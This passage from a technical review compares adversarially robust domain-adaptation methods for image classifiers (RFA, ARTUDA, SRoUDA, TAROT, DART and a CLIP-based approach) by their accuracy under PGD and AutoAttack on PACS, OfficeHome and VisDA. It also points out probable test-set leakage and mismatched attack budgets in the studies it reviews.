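| 8/255 | 1.7% | 67.5% | 25.6% | 68.4% |
| 16/255 | 0.05% | 39.5% | 0.8% | 41.7% |

Robust pretraining hardly matters at a perturbation budget of 2/255 but is essential at 16/255. Without it, the network trained on guessed labels had only 5.2% clean accuracy at 16/255, so training had failed altogether. The pretraining used a budget of only 1/255, so it can't have directly made the network resistant to attacks at 16/255. More likely, it provided initial weights from which adversarial training could succeed.

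Awais and colleagues also found that most of the gain in robustness came from robust pretraining. On OfficeHome with a budget of 3, presumably out of 255, replacing the ordinary ImageNet network with a robust one raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 5.81% to 43.42%. RFA raised it to 51.13%.

### Why the older methods score so much lower

RFA scored 51.13% in its own paper but 8.49% in TAROT's, mainly because TAROT's used a perturbation budget over five times as large. When Yang and colleagues lowered the budget to 4/255, RFA rose to about 43% and ARTUDA to 45.6%. The choice of attack also affects the score. At 16/255, RFA scored 16.15% under 20-step PGD, almost twice its AutoAttack score.

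ARTUDA did at least as well in the later tests as in the original ones when the attack budgets were similar. Lo and Patel report 41.3% accuracy when adapting from art to clip art, under three steps of PGD with a budget of 3. Yang and colleagues measured 44.4% on the same pair under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

The starting models also differ from those in the original papers. ARTUDA, SRoUDA, guessed labels and TAROT all started from the network pretrained at 1/255. This makes the comparison among them fairer, but it also helps ARTUDA, which was designed to work without such pretraining. RFA started from models pretrained at the test budget, which may have put it at a disadvantage, since Awais and colleagues deliberately chose a weakly robust starting model to protect clean accuracy.

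A more serious concern is that the test images were probably also used for training, because Yang and colleagues don't mention setting any target images aside. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, their network trained on guessed labels kept 92% of its clean accuracy on OfficeHome targets and 99% on Office-31, a smaller dataset of office objects. That is implausibly high for new images. Research on robust overfitting shows that a network can memorise the attacks around its training images, even if their labels are guesses. The ranking of the methods may still hold, but a deployed system would probably be much less robust than these scores suggest.

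### Results on target images kept out of training

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside for testing a fifth of the target images in PACS and OfficeHome and a tenth in VisDA. The table gives averages over all pairs of source and target domains, with AutoAttack at 2/255.

| Training | PACS, clean | PACS, attacked | OfficeHome, attacked | VisDA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, source images only | 65.7% | 47.0% | 29.9% | 28.5% |
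| ARTUDA | 74.6% | 58.1% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| SRoUDA | 76.1% | 64.0% | 38.7% | 51.2% |
| Guessed labels, adversarial training | 82.0% | 69.6% | 39.8% | 69.6% |
| Guessed labels, TRADES | 82.7% | 71.1% | 40.6% | 69.1% |
| DART, clean source images | 85.5% | 72.6% | 39.6% | 71.3% |

Most of the gain again came from guessed labels. On PACS, they raised accuracy under attack by 22.6 points over adversarial training on source images alone, and DART added only 1.5 points to the better of the two guessed-label methods. Both simple methods beat ARTUDA and SRoUDA on all three datasets.

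Each network had only one source domain, so the gain from unlabelled images looks larger than it would for a developer with several. Alhamoud and colleagues used adversarial training on three PACS domains, without target images, and reached 56.69% on the fourth at the same budget. That is still 13 points below the guessed-label result, although the two studies differ in other ways.

Wang and colleagues tuned all the methods in the table on a small set of labelled target images, which a developer with only unlabelled target images couldn't do. Robust accuracy would probably be lower if the developer had to choose the settings using source images.

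### Starting from CLIP

*A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* combines guessed labels with CLIP. The method first trains CLIP's last layers on clean and attacked source images. It then adds target images whose guessed label has a probability above a threshold, which starts at 85% and falls to 70% over two rounds. Despite the title, this second stage doesn't use conventional reinforcement learning.

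The paper reports average gains in robust accuracy over earlier methods of 34.5% on OfficeHome, 7.5% on VisDA and 5.4% on PACS, under 20-step PGD at 2/255. Some of this gain may come from CLIP, whose web training data probably included sketches and clip art. A comparison in which the older methods also start from CLIP would be needed to isolate the method's effect. Anyone repeating the work would also need to check the perturbation budget used in training, since the text gives 8/255 and the pseudocode gives 2/255.

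### Domains outside both training and adaptation

Unlabelled images from one new domain might also make a network more robust in others. Yang and colleagues tested this on OfficeHome with perturbations of up to 8/255. For example, they trained a network on labelled art and unlabelled photographs, then attacked it on clip art and product pictures. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 22.4% with guessed labels and 25.8% with TAROT over all 24 such combinations.

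TAROT's lead of 3.5 points is larger than its lead on the target domains. It seems to come from recognising more images, since TAROT's clean accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 37.9% for the guessed-label network. TAROT kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack (54% compared with 59%). The alignment may not be the cause of the lead, because TAROT also trains on labelled source images, whereas the guessed-label network trains only on target images.

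The published averages for these tests make TAROT's lead look much larger because they include the source domain. For art and photographs, the averages are 46.32% for TAROT and 29.34% for guessed labels, but TAROT led by about three points on the two unseen domains alone.

RFA can also work without target images because it needs only a robust network to imitate. Awais and colleagues added it to a domain generalisation method and tested an 18-layer network on PACS, leaving out one domain at a time.

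| Unseen domain | Clean, without RFA | Clean, with RFA | Attacked, without RFA | Attacked, with RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 77.93% | 76.56% | 0.00% | 23.15% |
| Cartoon | 80.29% | 76.83% | 0.13% | 51.58% |
| Sketch | 78.90% | 75.97% | 2.24% | 62.82% |
| Photo | 94.55% | 94.61% | 0.18% | 40.00% |
| Average | 82.92% | 81.00% | 0.64% | 44.38% |

The average accuracy under attack matches the guessed-label score on OfficeHome by coincidence. Clean accuracy fell by just 1.9 points, and the network labelled 62.82% of attacked sketches correctly without training on any sketches or attacking any source images. The robust ImageNet networks had already undergone adversarial training.

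The attack was probably the study's default, 20-step PGD with a budget of 3, so AutoAttack might lower these scores considerably. Under attack, the network kept 83% of its clean accuracy on sketches but only 30% on paintings. Part of that difference may come from the sketches' white backgrounds, where clipping cancels many of the attacker's changes.
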